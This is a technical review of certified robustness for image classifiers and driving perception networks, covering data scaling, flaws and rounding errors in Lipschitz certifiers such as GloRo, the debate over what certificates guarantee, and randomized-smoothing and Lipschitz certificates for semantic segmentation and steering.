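More training data also raises l2 certified accuracy substantially. On CIFAR-10, adding four million generated images to the 50,000 real ones raised the certified accuracy of Lai and colleagues' larger BRONet by 7.7 points at 36/255 and 12.0 at 108/255, or one to two points for each doubling of the training set. With generated images, LipNeXt's certified accuracy also rose with model size. Its largest CIFAR-10 version certifies 81.7 per cent of images at 36/255, more than the small BRONet classified correctly under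 attack, but still fewer at 108/255.

The rates are not strictly comparable, because the norms and radii differ and the scaling law covers only adversarial training at l-infinity 8/255. But interval training has clearly improved more slowly. At that radius, the best certified accuracy of ReLU networks has risen by about one point in five years, while the record accuracy under attack rose by three points in a single paper. Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT only on the original CIFAR-10 images, so their results don't show how much generated data could narrow the 37-point training gap.

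### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

The predicted plateau could come from a flaw in the law, or from some attacked images having no right answer. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The three researchers then classified the unaltered versions.

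On average, people's accuracy was 25 per cent lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If they had labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average over the whole test set would be 90.5 per cent, close to the plateau. GPT-4's would be 85.3 per cent. The human average agrees with the plateau less closely than it appears to, because the second formula gives 87 per cent and people also misclassified some of the unaltered images. Those mistakes account for roughly a third of the human error.

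Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, 7.3 per cent of the test set, were invalid. In 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, which suggests that the attack had made the image look like a different, recognisable object. The rest showed nothing clear. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent, and the estimated human average from 90.5 to 96.5 per cent.

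Three people from one research group are a small sample, and they knew the dataset well. The attacks also targeted one particular network, so other images that people would misread may exist near the ones it classified correctly.

The finding also matters for certificates, because the perturbation ball around a test image is the same for every network. If a ball of radius 8/255 contains a picture that people take for a different animal, a certificate there guarantees that the network will give that picture the original image's label. Certified accuracy counts this as a success, although a network that changed its answer would agree better with human judgement. A certified accuracy of 100 per cent at this radius would therefore be undesirable even if someone could achieve it.

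## Certificates that were wrong or misread

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy only if the certifier is sound. Researchers usually prove soundness for an algorithm that uses exact arithmetic, but the program that issues the certificates can contain bugs, and both the program and the network round their results.

### Three flaws in the GloRo code

In 2021, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published GloRo (globally robust networks), a method for training and certifying Lipschitz networks. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) report three flaws in GloRo's published code, each of which can make it certify inputs that are not robust. They found the flaws while writing a certifier of the same kind in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check by proof that code meets its specification.

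The most damaging flaw was in the estimate of each layer's Lipschitz constant. Like LiResNet, GloRo uses power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector v by MᵀM, where M is the layer's weight matrix. The code should rescale v to length 1 after each step, but it divided v by its length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid dividing by zero. If the weights are small, the added 10⁻⁹ can be larger than the length. With a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one step shrinks a vector of length 1 to 10⁻¹⁰, and dividing by 10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁹ gives a length of about 0.09 instead of 1. In this example, the estimated constant was about 6 per cent too low.

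Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network without any defence, to an accuracy of 98.45 per cent. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These changes cancel, so the network was as fragile as before, but GloRo's estimate of its sensitivity became very small. The code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 per cent at an l2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13 per cent. Anyone who publishes a network could use this trick to make it look robust.

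The second flaw was in how the code handled ties. GloRo compares the top score with the highest score that any other class could reach within the radius. The code should have excluded only the winning class from the other side of this comparison, but it excluded every class tied with it. If all the scores are equal, no classes remain to compare, and the input passes at any radius even though it lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues did so for three image classifiers.

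The third flaw came from rounding. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest numbers that the usual 32-bit format can represent at full precision, the computed Lipschitz constant became zero, so every input passed certification at every radius.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Power iteration can produce a wrong certificate even when the code has no bugs. At each step, it estimates the layer's Lipschitz constant as ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which the layer's matrix M stretches the current vector v. The true constant, the spectral norm of M, is the largest such factor over all vectors, so the estimate approaches it from below. Stopping early therefore gives an estimate that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

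Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, a 2023 method that approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts with M₀ = M and computes Mᵢ₊₁ = MᵢᵀMᵢ, which squares the spectral norm at each step. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm. After n steps,

spectral norm of M ≤ (Frobenius norm of Mₙ)^(1/2ⁿ).

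The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest stretch dominate the others. For example, a matrix that doubles the first of two coordinates and leaves the second unchanged has a spectral norm of 2.

| Steps | Power iteration, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

The first estimate from power iteration would make the certified radius 26 per cent too large, while the first Gram estimate would make it 11 per cent too small.

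The Dafny program runs Gram iteration in exact fractions. It cuts the entries to 16 decimal places after each step to keep them short, and adds a bound on the resulting error. For a CIFAR-10 network with 1,536 hidden neurons, the iteration took 19 hours, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. The program certified fewer test images than GloRo's code did on the same networks, by 0.02 percentage points on MNIST, 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.30 on CIFAR-10.

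GloRo's estimates were therefore close to the verified bounds for networks that nobody had tampered with. The false score of 98.42 per cent came from the rescaling error, and Tobler and colleagues report no false certificates caused by stopping power iteration early. They consider GloRo's code good enough for training but recommend a verified certifier for issuing certificates.

### Rounding in the deployed network

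The Dafny proof assumes that the network calculates with real numbers, but computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. Murray (2026) studied the consequences in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The relative error of one operation is normally at most 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 parts in 100 million) in the 32-bit format, float32, and at most 2⁻¹¹ (about 1 part in 2,000) in the 16-bit format, float16.

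Rounding can make the outputs for two almost identical inputs differ by a whole rounding step. The ratio of output change to input change then has no upper limit, so the network as executed has no Lipschitz constant, even if its real-number version does. A certificate could still be valid if its safety margin were wide enough to absorb the rounding, since the Lipschitz bound usually overestimates how fast the scores change.

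Murray tested this on the three image classifiers from the Dafny study, looking for pairs of inputs where the verified program certified the first but the network classified the second differently, even though it was within the certified radius. A simple search near the decision boundaries found 30 such pairs for each network. The radii were tiny in float32, from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and larger in float16, from 0.0004 to 0.009. A separate search at the usual radii, starting from ordinary test images, found no false certificates.

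An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added one million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, then changed the output layer to subtract the effect. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and they leave the Lipschitz constant unchanged. But neighbouring float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding produces errors that the subtraction does not remove. The altered network still classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 at a radius of 0.3. Murray showed that 24 of those certificates were false by finding, for each, another valid 8-bit image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9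 per cent of all certificates issued.

### The cost of allowing for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant can't repair the certificates, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount at any distance. Murray instead bounds how far rounding can move the margin between two classes. The proof that the margin stays positive at another input x′ in the ball has three steps:

1. The real-number margin at x is at least the computed margin minus a rounding bound E₁.
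2. Moving from x to x′ lowers the real-number margin by at most L × ε, where L is the margin's Lipschitz constant.
3. The computed margin at x′ is lower than the real-number one by at most a second rounding bound, E₂, which holds throughout the ball.

The program therefore issues a certificate only if

computed margin at x > L × ε + E₁ + E₂

for every rival class. It computes E₁ and E₂ layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, then adds new error that grows with the size of its inputs and the number of terms it sums. The program also checks that no value in the ball can exceed the largest number the format can hold.

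Before deployment, a developer can tighten the bounds by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the two runs differ. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters, divided here into 62 classes.

| Dataset and l2 radius | Assuming real numbers | Allowing for float32 | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
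| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST, 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy, while an EMNIST network with the same architecture loses less than one point. Murray attributes the difference to the task. CIFAR-10 images have more values, which makes them longer vectors, and rounding errors grow with vector length. The certified radius is also smaller, so the errors are large compared with L × ε. The lost certificates may still be correct, but the worst-case bounds can't confirm them.

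Murray also made Gram iteration practical by running it in 64-bit arithmetic and tracking the rounding error. The calculation for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds instead of many hours.

Rounding affects other kinds of certificate too. On the same CIFAR-10 network, Murray ran a version of DeepPoly that can account for rounding, using an l-infinity cube inside the l2 ball. Certified accuracy fell from 41.3 per cent assuming real arithmetic to 3.0 per cent with most of the float32 rounding included. The leading tools in the verification competition, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, assume real arithmetic throughout. Jia and Rinard had already exploited rounding in 2021 to find false certificates from complete verifiers.

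### Larger networks in lower precision

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt, with up to two billion parameters, in a 16-bit format. Two of Murray's results suggest that larger networks and lower precision both make sound certification harder. On a physics dataset, widening a network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer raised the loss of certificates to rounding from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, although 64-bit measurements reduced this to at most 1.4 points. In float16, the method certified nothing on any network.

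Murray's program rejects a network if any layer's number of inputs, multiplied by the relative rounding error, is 1 or more. In float16, a layer reaches this limit at 2,048 inputs. The 32-layer LipNeXt with one billion parameters has a width of 4,096, so it exceeds the program's limit for float16 but not for float32.

These results do not show that any LipNeXt certificate is false, because Murray cites LipNeXt only as an example of scale and did not test it. The float16 counterexamples came from much smaller networks, and the largest radius among them, 0.009, is about one sixteenth of 36/255. Hardware that multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in 32 bits would round less, and Murray's theory doesn't cover this case. The precision used to run the finished network also matters, and it may differ from the precision used in training.

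Hu and colleagues describe low-precision training as stable, but stable training does not prove that the stored matrices are orthogonal. Gram iteration could replace the assumed spectral norm of 1 with an upper bound on each matrix's true norm. A full certificate would also have to account for rounding while the network runs, including in its final pooling layer, which takes square roots and so falls outside Murray's theory.

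### What a sound certificate is worth

Researchers also disagree about how much protection a correct certificate provides. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may create a false sense of security. They point out that an input an attacker has already altered can also be certified, so a certificate doesn't show whether an attack has taken place. Mangal and colleagues argue that robustness in a small ball around an input is a minimum requirement where security matters, and that proof ends the cycle in which each new defence is broken by a stronger attack.

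We can test these arguments on a classifier with a single input x, which answers A when x is positive and B when x is negative. The certifier is exact, so the certified radius is the distance from x to zero. The original input is 0.3, and its correct label is A.

If an attacker moves the input by 0.5, to −0.2, the classifier wrongly answers B, with a certified radius of 0.2. This confirms Cullen and colleagues' point that attacked inputs can have certificates. But a system designed for attacks of up to 0.5 should accept only answers with a certified radius of at least 0.5, so it would reject this one. Mangal and colleagues' guarantee for inputs certified as they arrive relies on this check.

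An attacker who can move the input by 1.0 can reach −0.7, where the wrong answer passes the check. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the attacker that no one can verify from the certificate. The example also supports the claim about a minimum requirement, because the same attacker can move the input by 0.4, which is enough to change the answer. However, the requirement may be too strict for some systems. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the usual threat model gives the attacker complete control over the input, which a real attacker may not have.

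Cullen and colleagues also argue that published certificates help attackers, citing their own 2024 work on using certificates to guide attacks. In the example, an attacker who sees a published radius of 0.3 learns that smaller changes cannot work and that the boundary is exactly 0.3 away. For an image, the radius gives no direction and is usually only a lower bound on the distance, but an attacker can still use it to skip changes that are too small. This may make an attack faster, though attacks inside the certified ball remain impossible. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. With a Lipschitz network, an attacker who has the weights could still calculate the radius.

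The MNIST network with the halved and doubled weights is a harder test of the claim that proof ends the cycle of attacks and defenses. Its certificates should have ruled out every attack within a distance of 1.58, yet ordinary attacks succeeded on most of the images. Mangal and colleagues assume a sound certifier, so the case does not refute their argument, but an attacker can target the certifier's code or arithmetic instead of the network's decision boundary. Attacking certified networks is therefore still useful, because a single success inside a certified ball proves that the certificate is wrong.

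Both sides agree that a sound certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same within its radius and norm, but not that the prediction is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always returns the same class and so is certified at every input. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its certified accuracy, the measure that Mangal and colleagues use, would be only 10 per cent. A user who sees one certificate at a time would not see that score.

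The remaining disagreement is mainly about how people will use certificates. Cullen and colleagues consider the argument that partial protection is better than none, but they expect users who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other safeguards. They present no study of people using certified models and call for research on the question. Mangal and colleagues note that few practitioners have adopted certified defences, so there is little experience to settle the disagreement.

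Cullen and colleagues also ask for openly developed certification code that outsiders can audit, modelled on OpenDP, a privacy library whose developers check both its code and its proofs. The GloRo flaws support this request, and Tobler and colleagues' program meets part of it for small, fully connected networks. Murray's faster certifier relies on theorems checked by the proof assistant Rocq, but its Python code is unverified.

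## Certified perception for driving

An automated car must locate objects as well as identify them. Semantic segmentation networks do this by assigning every pixel a class, such as road, car, person or sky. The usual test set is Cityscapes, which contains street scenes from 50 cities and is scored on 19 classes. Each image has 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so certifying one means certifying up to 2.1 million pixel labels. Exact verification is far from this scale. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* that even the leading verification competitions have included only simple segmentation networks with fewer than one million parameters.

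### A vote for every pixel

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows how to use randomized smoothing instead. The network segments many noisy copies of a frame, and each pixel takes the class predicted for it in most of the copies.

Two simpler versions of this idea fail. The first treats the whole segmentation map as a single answer, which must appear in a majority of the noisy copies. If each of the 2.1 million pixels independently kept its class in all but one in a million copies, the same complete map would still appear in only 12 per cent of them. The second certifies each pixel separately and takes the smallest radius in the frame, so one unstable pixel at the edge of a kerb can make the certificate useless for all the others.

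Fischer and colleagues' program, SegCertify, lets unstable pixels abstain. The developer chooses a threshold τ of at least one half, and the program gives a pixel a class only if the votes show that this class has a probability above τ under noise. By the same argument as for whole images, every pixel that does not abstain keeps its class under any l2 perturbation of size up to

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ).

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.17. Raising τ to 0.95 increases R to 0.41, but more pixels then abstain.

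The number of pixels also creates a statistical problem. If each pixel's certificate had a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, a single frame could contain about 2,100 false certificates. SegCertify instead limits the chance of even one false certificate in the frame to 0.1 per cent. For each pixel, it computes a p-value, the probability that the winning class would receive at least this many votes if its true probability were only τ. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest method, accepts a pixel only if its p-value is at most 0.001 divided by the number of pixels, or about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, this raises the number of votes a pixel needs only from 89, if tested alone, to 98 in a full frame.

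Fischer and colleagues use the Holm correction, which gives the same guarantee but accepts more pixels. It sorts the N pixels by p-value, tests the smallest against 0.001/N, the next against 0.001/(N − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. After about 77 per cent of the pixels in a frame have passed, 97 votes are enough for the rest. With either correction, a full frame needs at least 75 copies at τ = 0.75 and 419 at τ = 0.95, even if all the copies agree.

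The table gives results, in per cent, for 100 Cityscapes images. The model is HRNetV2, a convolutional network that Fischer and colleagues trained on noisy images. At half scale, the program shrinks the image to half its height and width, segments it, and enlarges the result. Abstentions count as errors.

| Scale and number of copies | l2 radius | Certified pixel accuracy | Pixels abstaining | Seconds per image |
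|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 100 | 0.17 | 88 | 11 | 93 |
| Full, 100 | 0.34 | 34 | 40 | 92 |
| Half, 100 | 0.17 | 88 | 6 | 76 |
| Half, 100 | 0.34 | 86 | 10 | 76 |
| Quarter, 500 | 0.41 | 83 | 11 | 229 |
| Quarter, 500 | 0.82 | 77 | 20 | 230 |
| Several scales combined, 100 | 0.17 | 88 | 9 | 1,041 |

Shrinking the image helps at high noise levels because it averages out much of the noise before it reaches the network. At radius 0.34, this raised certified accuracy from 34 to 86 per cent.

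With ordinary training and no certificate, the same architecture labels 97 per cent of pixels correctly, nine points more than with the certificate at radius 0.17. The loss is larger in mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted and true regions overlap for each class and weights all classes equally. At full scale, this score falls from 0.81 to 0.59. Road, buildings and sky fill most of a street picture, so pixel accuracy depends little on small objects. A person who takes up 40 by 100 pixels covers 0.2 per cent of the frame, so a network could miss that person completely with almost no effect on its pixel accuracy.

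The certified radii are also tiny for images of this size. A Cityscapes frame has 6.3 million colour values, and an l2 radius of 0.17 allows a change of one 8-bit step in about 1,850 of them. Darkening the whole frame by one step, which nobody would notice, is a perturbation of length 9.8, or 58 times the radius.

### Broader labels and cleaner frames

At many pixels where certification abstains, the predictions are split between related classes, such as car and truck. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) certify these pixels under a broader label. They arrange the Cityscapes classes in a hierarchy, where a bus is a vehicle and a vehicle is a dynamic obstacle. Their program first runs a few noisy copies of the image and measures the average gap between the two most probable classes at each pixel. The smaller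 the gap, the broader the label it tries to certify. It then draws fresh copies, counts a vote for "bus" as a vote for "vehicle" where it has chosen that level, and applies SegCertify's test. It needs fresh copies because choosing labels from the same votes used in the test would certify some pixels by luck.

On 100 Cityscapes images at a radius of 0.17, the hierarchical method lowered the share of pixels on which it abstained from 7.3 to 5.2 per cent. On ACDC, a set of street scenes in adverse conditions, the share fell from 21.8 to 16.4 per cent. Pixels along the boundaries of objects remained the hardest. On ACDC, SegCertify abstained on 35 per cent of them and the hierarchical method on 25 per cent.

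A program could certify everything by using a label that covers all the classes, so Anani and colleagues give less credit for broader labels. A correct label that covers G of the 19 classes scores 1 − ln G/ln 19, so one that covers two classes scores 0.76. The average gain on this measure is small, from 0.89 to 0.90 on Cityscapes and from 0.62 to 0.63 on ACDC. The average may understate the benefit for driving, since a car can often decide whether to brake without knowing whether the obstacle is a car or a truck.

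Another way to reduce abstentions is to remove the noise before segmentation, as Carlini and colleagues did for classifiers. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) combined the same kind of denoiser, with 552 million parameters, and a vision transformer with 571 million. Neither model needed special training. Using 100 copies of each Cityscapes image, the method certified 77 per cent of pixels and abstained on 24 per cent at radius 0.17. The corresponding figures were 65 and 36 per cent at radius 0.34, and 47 and 53 per cent at radius 0.67.

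Laousy and colleagues report an average improvement of 21 points over SegCertify on Cityscapes and Pascal-Context, a set of everyday photographs. The Cityscapes improvement depends on their choice to compare against SegCertify's full-scale results, including the 34 per cent at radius 0.34. Fischer and colleagues' half-scale run had already reached 86 per cent at that radius with a much simpler system, and their quarter-scale run with 500 copies certified 77 per cent at 0.82, a larger radius than Laousy and colleagues tested. On Pascal-Context the improvement is real. At radius 0.34, their system reached 54 per cent, against at most 36 per cent for SegCertify.

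The denoiser probably did worse on street scenes because it accepts only 256-by-256-pixel images. The program has to shrink each Cityscapes frame to one thirty-second of its pixels and then enlarge it, which blurs distant objects. After this step, the size of the segmentation network mattered little. An ordinary HRNet behind the same denoiser, working at quarter scale, certified 78, 68 and 46 per cent at the three radii, almost the same as the transformer.

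### Certifying a frame in one pass

Lipschitz networks do not need a vote, and Massena and colleagues built one for segmentation by putting orthogonal layers into a design based on DeepLabV3, a standard convolutional network. Like LipNeXt, their network has no attention layers.

Each pixel has its own certified radius, which the program computes from the pixel's margin as it would for a classifier. The Lipschitz constant applies to the scores of all pixels together, so an attacker has to share one budget among them. A perturbation of size ε can change a group of pixels with radii r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on only if

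r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + … ≤ ε².

The program sorts the pixels from least to most robust and adds up the squares of their radii until the sum reaches ε². The number of pixels counted is the most that any attack of size ε could change. If every pixel had a radius of only 0.01, an attack of size 0.1 could change any one of them but no more than 100 in total. The true number may be smaller, because the bound also allows combinations of score changes that no input could produce.

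The same sorted list also shows how large an attack must be to push accuracy below a chosen level. Massena and colleagues define a version that a car could use on the road, where no true labels exist. It compares the network's predictions under attack with its original predictions, and so guarantees that most of the map stays the same, whether or not the map is right.

The comparison between the method and SegCertify used Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and an A100 graphics card. The Lipschitz results cover the whole test set, while the smoothing results come from 100 images and a separate, unconstrained network.

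| Method | l2 radius | Certified pixel accuracy (%) | Network runs per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 0.1 | 81.8 | 1 | about 0.1 |
| Smoothing | 0.1 | 53.5 | 60 | 60 |
| Smoothing | 0.1 | 83.1 | 80 | 62 |
| Lipschitz | 0.17 | 77.3 | 1 | about 0.1 |
| Smoothing | 0.17 | 38.9 | 60 | 60 |
| Smoothing | 0.17 | 84.8 | 120 | 63 |

With enough copies, smoothing certifies 1.3 points more at radius 0.1 and 7.5 points more at radius 0.17, but takes about 600 times as long. It does poorly with 60 copies because of the correction for testing many pixels. At radius 0.17 and a noise level of 0.2, which Massena and colleagues used for the run with 120 copies, certifying a pixel takes at least 95 copies, even if the vote is unanimous. With 60 copies, they had to double the noise, and the network made many more mistakes.

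### Eight cameras at 30 frames a second

A car with eight cameras, each recording 30 frames a second, must process 240 frames a second. With 100 noisy copies per frame, that is 24,000 network evaluations a second. Fischer and colleagues' ordinary HRNet took 0.52 seconds for one full-size image on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, so the car would need roughly 12,500 of these cards.

Better engineering could reduce the computing time. Fischer and colleagues' program spent about 30 seconds per image computing p-values, but a pixel with 100 votes has only 101 possible counts, so a short table of p-values could replace almost all of this work. At τ = 0.75, the network would still need 18,000 evaluations a second, even with the minimum of 75 copies per frame.

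The certificates apply to the smoothed network, so the car would still have to run the network on many noisy copies of every frame and take a vote, even if the developer certified only a test set before the car went on sale. When speed matters, Fischer and colleagues suggest using fewer copies and accepting a higher chance of error, but this weakens the guarantee.

A Lipschitz network needs only 240 evaluations a second for eight cameras, because one pass gives both the answer and the certificate. Each evaluation takes 0.1 seconds on an A100, so one card can process ten frames a second and eight cameras would need 24 cards, for images half the size of a full Cityscapes frame. Massena and colleagues describe their network as compatible with real-time use, but at this speed that is true only for one camera at a reduced frame rate. Faster chips, batching and smaller networks could make up a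 factor of 24, but not a factor of several thousand. The delay also matters, because a car at 30 miles an hour travels 1.3 metres in 0.1 seconds but more than 800 metres in the 62 seconds that smoothing took.

### Changes that roads produce

Fog, a low sun or a bump in the road changes most of the pixel values in a frame, and the total change is far larger than any certified l2 radius. But the values change together, and a few numbers can often describe the whole change. This can make robustness to such changes easier to certify than robustness to much fainter pixel noise.

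For example, suppose a neuron adds up the 7,056 colour values of a small image, 84 by 28 pixels, using weights of equal size w and random sign. If each value can change independently by up to ε, the sum can change by up to 7,056 × w × ε. If all the values brighten by the same amount ε, most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically changes by about 84 × w × ε. Branching is also easier with a single brightness setting, because cutting its range into 16 parts gives only 16 subproblems, whereas cutting the range of every colour value in half gives 2 to the power of 7,056.

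Smoothing can use the same advantage by adding noise to, for example, the angle of a rotation instead of the pixels. The limits that depend on dimension then involve only the number of angles. Fischer and colleagues tried this on point clouds, each describing an object by 2,048 points on its surface. A PointNetV2 network that labelled the parts of each object reached 69 per cent accuracy with certificates against three-dimensional rotations, compared with about 90 per cent for an undefended network. The objects were computer models from the ShapeNet collection, not laser scans of streets. Rotations are also easier to certify for point clouds than for photographs, because the new position of each point can be calculated exactly. Rotating a photograph requires estimating new pixel values, and the proof must allow for the error.

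Camera motion can be described with at most six numbers, three for position and three for direction, but it is hard to certify because a pixel at the edge of an object can jump from one colour to another when the camera moves. The camera movements in the 2025 verification competition were only about a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 30 miles an hour moves 45 centimetres between frames, more than 40,000 times as far.

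Many cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *COMMIT* (2024) presents the first certification framework for such combined systems. It covers semantic transformations, which are recognisable changes to the scene such as rotation. In its experiments, systems with several sensors were more robust than those with one, and how a system combined its sensors made an important difference. A second sensor helps most when the same disturbance does not affect both. Fog and glare mainly harm cameras, and heavy rain can disrupt lidar, but rotating an object changes what both record.

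Adversarial patches are a harder case for pixel-based certificates. A sticker that covers 100 by 100 pixels can change 30,000 colour values by any amount, which gives an l2 length of up to 173. Patch certificates therefore rely on the sticker's limited area. In Levine and Feizi's 2020 method, a classifier labels many copies of the image, each showing only one narrow vertical band, and each label counts as one vote. With an image 1,000 pixels wide, bands 25 pixels wide and a sticker 40 pixels wide, the sticker can appear in at most 64 of the 1,000 copies. If a class leads by more than 128 votes, the sticker cannot change the result, wherever the attacker puts it. Yatsura and co-workers extended patch certificates to segmentation in 2023.

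An object detector needs a different guarantee, because attackers usually try to make it miss an object. Against a sticker, it would be enough to prove that the detector still finds the object in some masked copy of the image that hides the sticker but shows the object. For ordinary pixel noise, Chiang and co-workers certified detectors in 2020 with median smoothing, which takes the median position of each edge of a box over many noisy copies of the image. At σ = 0.25, an attack of size 0.17 can move that median no further than the 25th or 75th percentile of the original positions. This limits how far a box can shift, but driving also requires a guarantee that the box will not disappear.

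### Steering between the test conditions

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, September 2026) is the most direct work on road conditions. It covers networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command. All the driving took place in the CARLA simulator at 20 miles an hour, on a highway and an urban arterial. For each road, one network was trained only in clear conditions and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks are small. The two for the highway have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons, and the two for the arterial have 50,944 and 101,888.

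At regular points along each road, the simulator produced the same view in clear conditions and in fog, for example. The verifier then considered every blend of the two pictures:

x(s) = clear image + s × (foggy image − clear image), for s from 0 to 1.

The program divided this range into 16 parts and used CROWN on each to bound how far the steering could move from its value in clear conditions. A more elaborate version of CROWN took much longer and gained almost nothing. With only four parts, one bound was 7 per cent above the limit.

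To decide how much change is acceptable, Ghalan and colleagues started from the width of the lane. It leaves 0.668 metres on each side of the car. A constant steering error e, in radians, moves a car sideways by

v² × T² × e / (2L)

after T seconds, where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. They set T to 1.85 seconds, based on the highway runs in which cars began to leave the lane, which gives a limit of about 0.84 degrees. A network earns a certificate if its average steering change over the whole route stays within this limit, even when the strength of the fog varies from point to point in the worst possible way.

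The table compares the proofs with three simulated laps in each condition. It omits clear conditions, where the certificate is true by definition.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear training | in lane, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed training | in lane, certified | in lane, certified | in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear training | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
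| Arterial, mixed training | in lane, not certified | in lane, not certified | in lane, certified |

The proofs match the driving results in 10 of the 12 cases. The six highway cases are weaker evidence because T came from those same runs, although the verdicts hold over a fairly wide range of T. In the other two cases, both for the arterial network with mixed training, the verifier found actual combinations of fog or darkness that push the average 18 and 21 per cent past the limit. In these combinations, the strength changes from one point to the next so that every error pushes the car the same way, which did not happen in any lap. The network stays within the limit at any constant strength of fog or darkness.

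Ghalan and colleagues also looked for failures at strengths of fog and low sun in which nobody had driven. On the arterial, the clear-trained network's average steering change was 0.69 of the limit in full fog and 0.37 in full low sun, so the network would have passed a check at full strength alone in both conditions. However, the average was 1.01 times the limit at 41 per cent fog and 1.87 times at 60 per cent low sun. They use these results to explain why the car left its lane on every lap, but the car drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated average was within the limit. They have not yet driven at the intermediate strengths.

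A more likely explanation is that the average misses some failures. A network that steers too far left on half the route and too far right on the other half can have an average error of zero. Once a car has drifted, it also sees views that the verifier did not check. In the certified low-sun case on the arterial, the car still drifted 2.19 feet, which was all of the available margin.

Blending two pictures is also only an approximation of weather. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a physical formula for fog that reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulated fog. They left out rain because its random drops do not fit a blend of two fixed pictures. Within these limits, the proof covers far more combinations than testing could. On the arterial it spans 133 points, and ten strengths at each point give 10¹³³ combinations. The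 verifier covered them in a few minutes on one graphics card.

### From a certified frame to a safe stop

A certificate for a frame says nothing about how fast the car is going or how far away an obstacle is. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, judge perception by whether the car can still stop in time. At a speed of s kilometres an hour, the stopping distance in metres is

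s × r/3.6 + s²/(250 × f),

where r is the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 30 miles an hour with a reaction time of one second, this gives 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. A detector that first recognises a stop sign from 40 metres is therefore good enough on the dry road but not on the wet one, even if the pixel certificates are identical. In Vassilev and colleagues' simulations, fog and low sun reduced detection the most, and distant objects suffered more than near ones.

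No formula converts certified pixel accuracy into a collision rate. The certified label may be wrong, the person crossing the road may be among the uncertified pixels, or the disturbance may be larger than the certified radius. Errors in successive frames are also correlated, because a sticker on a sign stays there as the car approaches. Multiplying single-frame failure rates would therefore underestimate the risk that every frame fails.

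An uncertified frame may still be safe. Massena and colleagues attacked their Lipschitz networks on 500 photographs of pets and found that, as with BRONet, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack widened as the radius grew. Some uncertified pixels are therefore probably robust. In Fischer and colleagues' best runs on street scenes at radius 0.17, the model abstained on 6 to 11 per cent of pixels, so a car that stopped at every abstention would never move. A car would need a rule for which abstentions matter, such as those in its own lane and within stopping distance.

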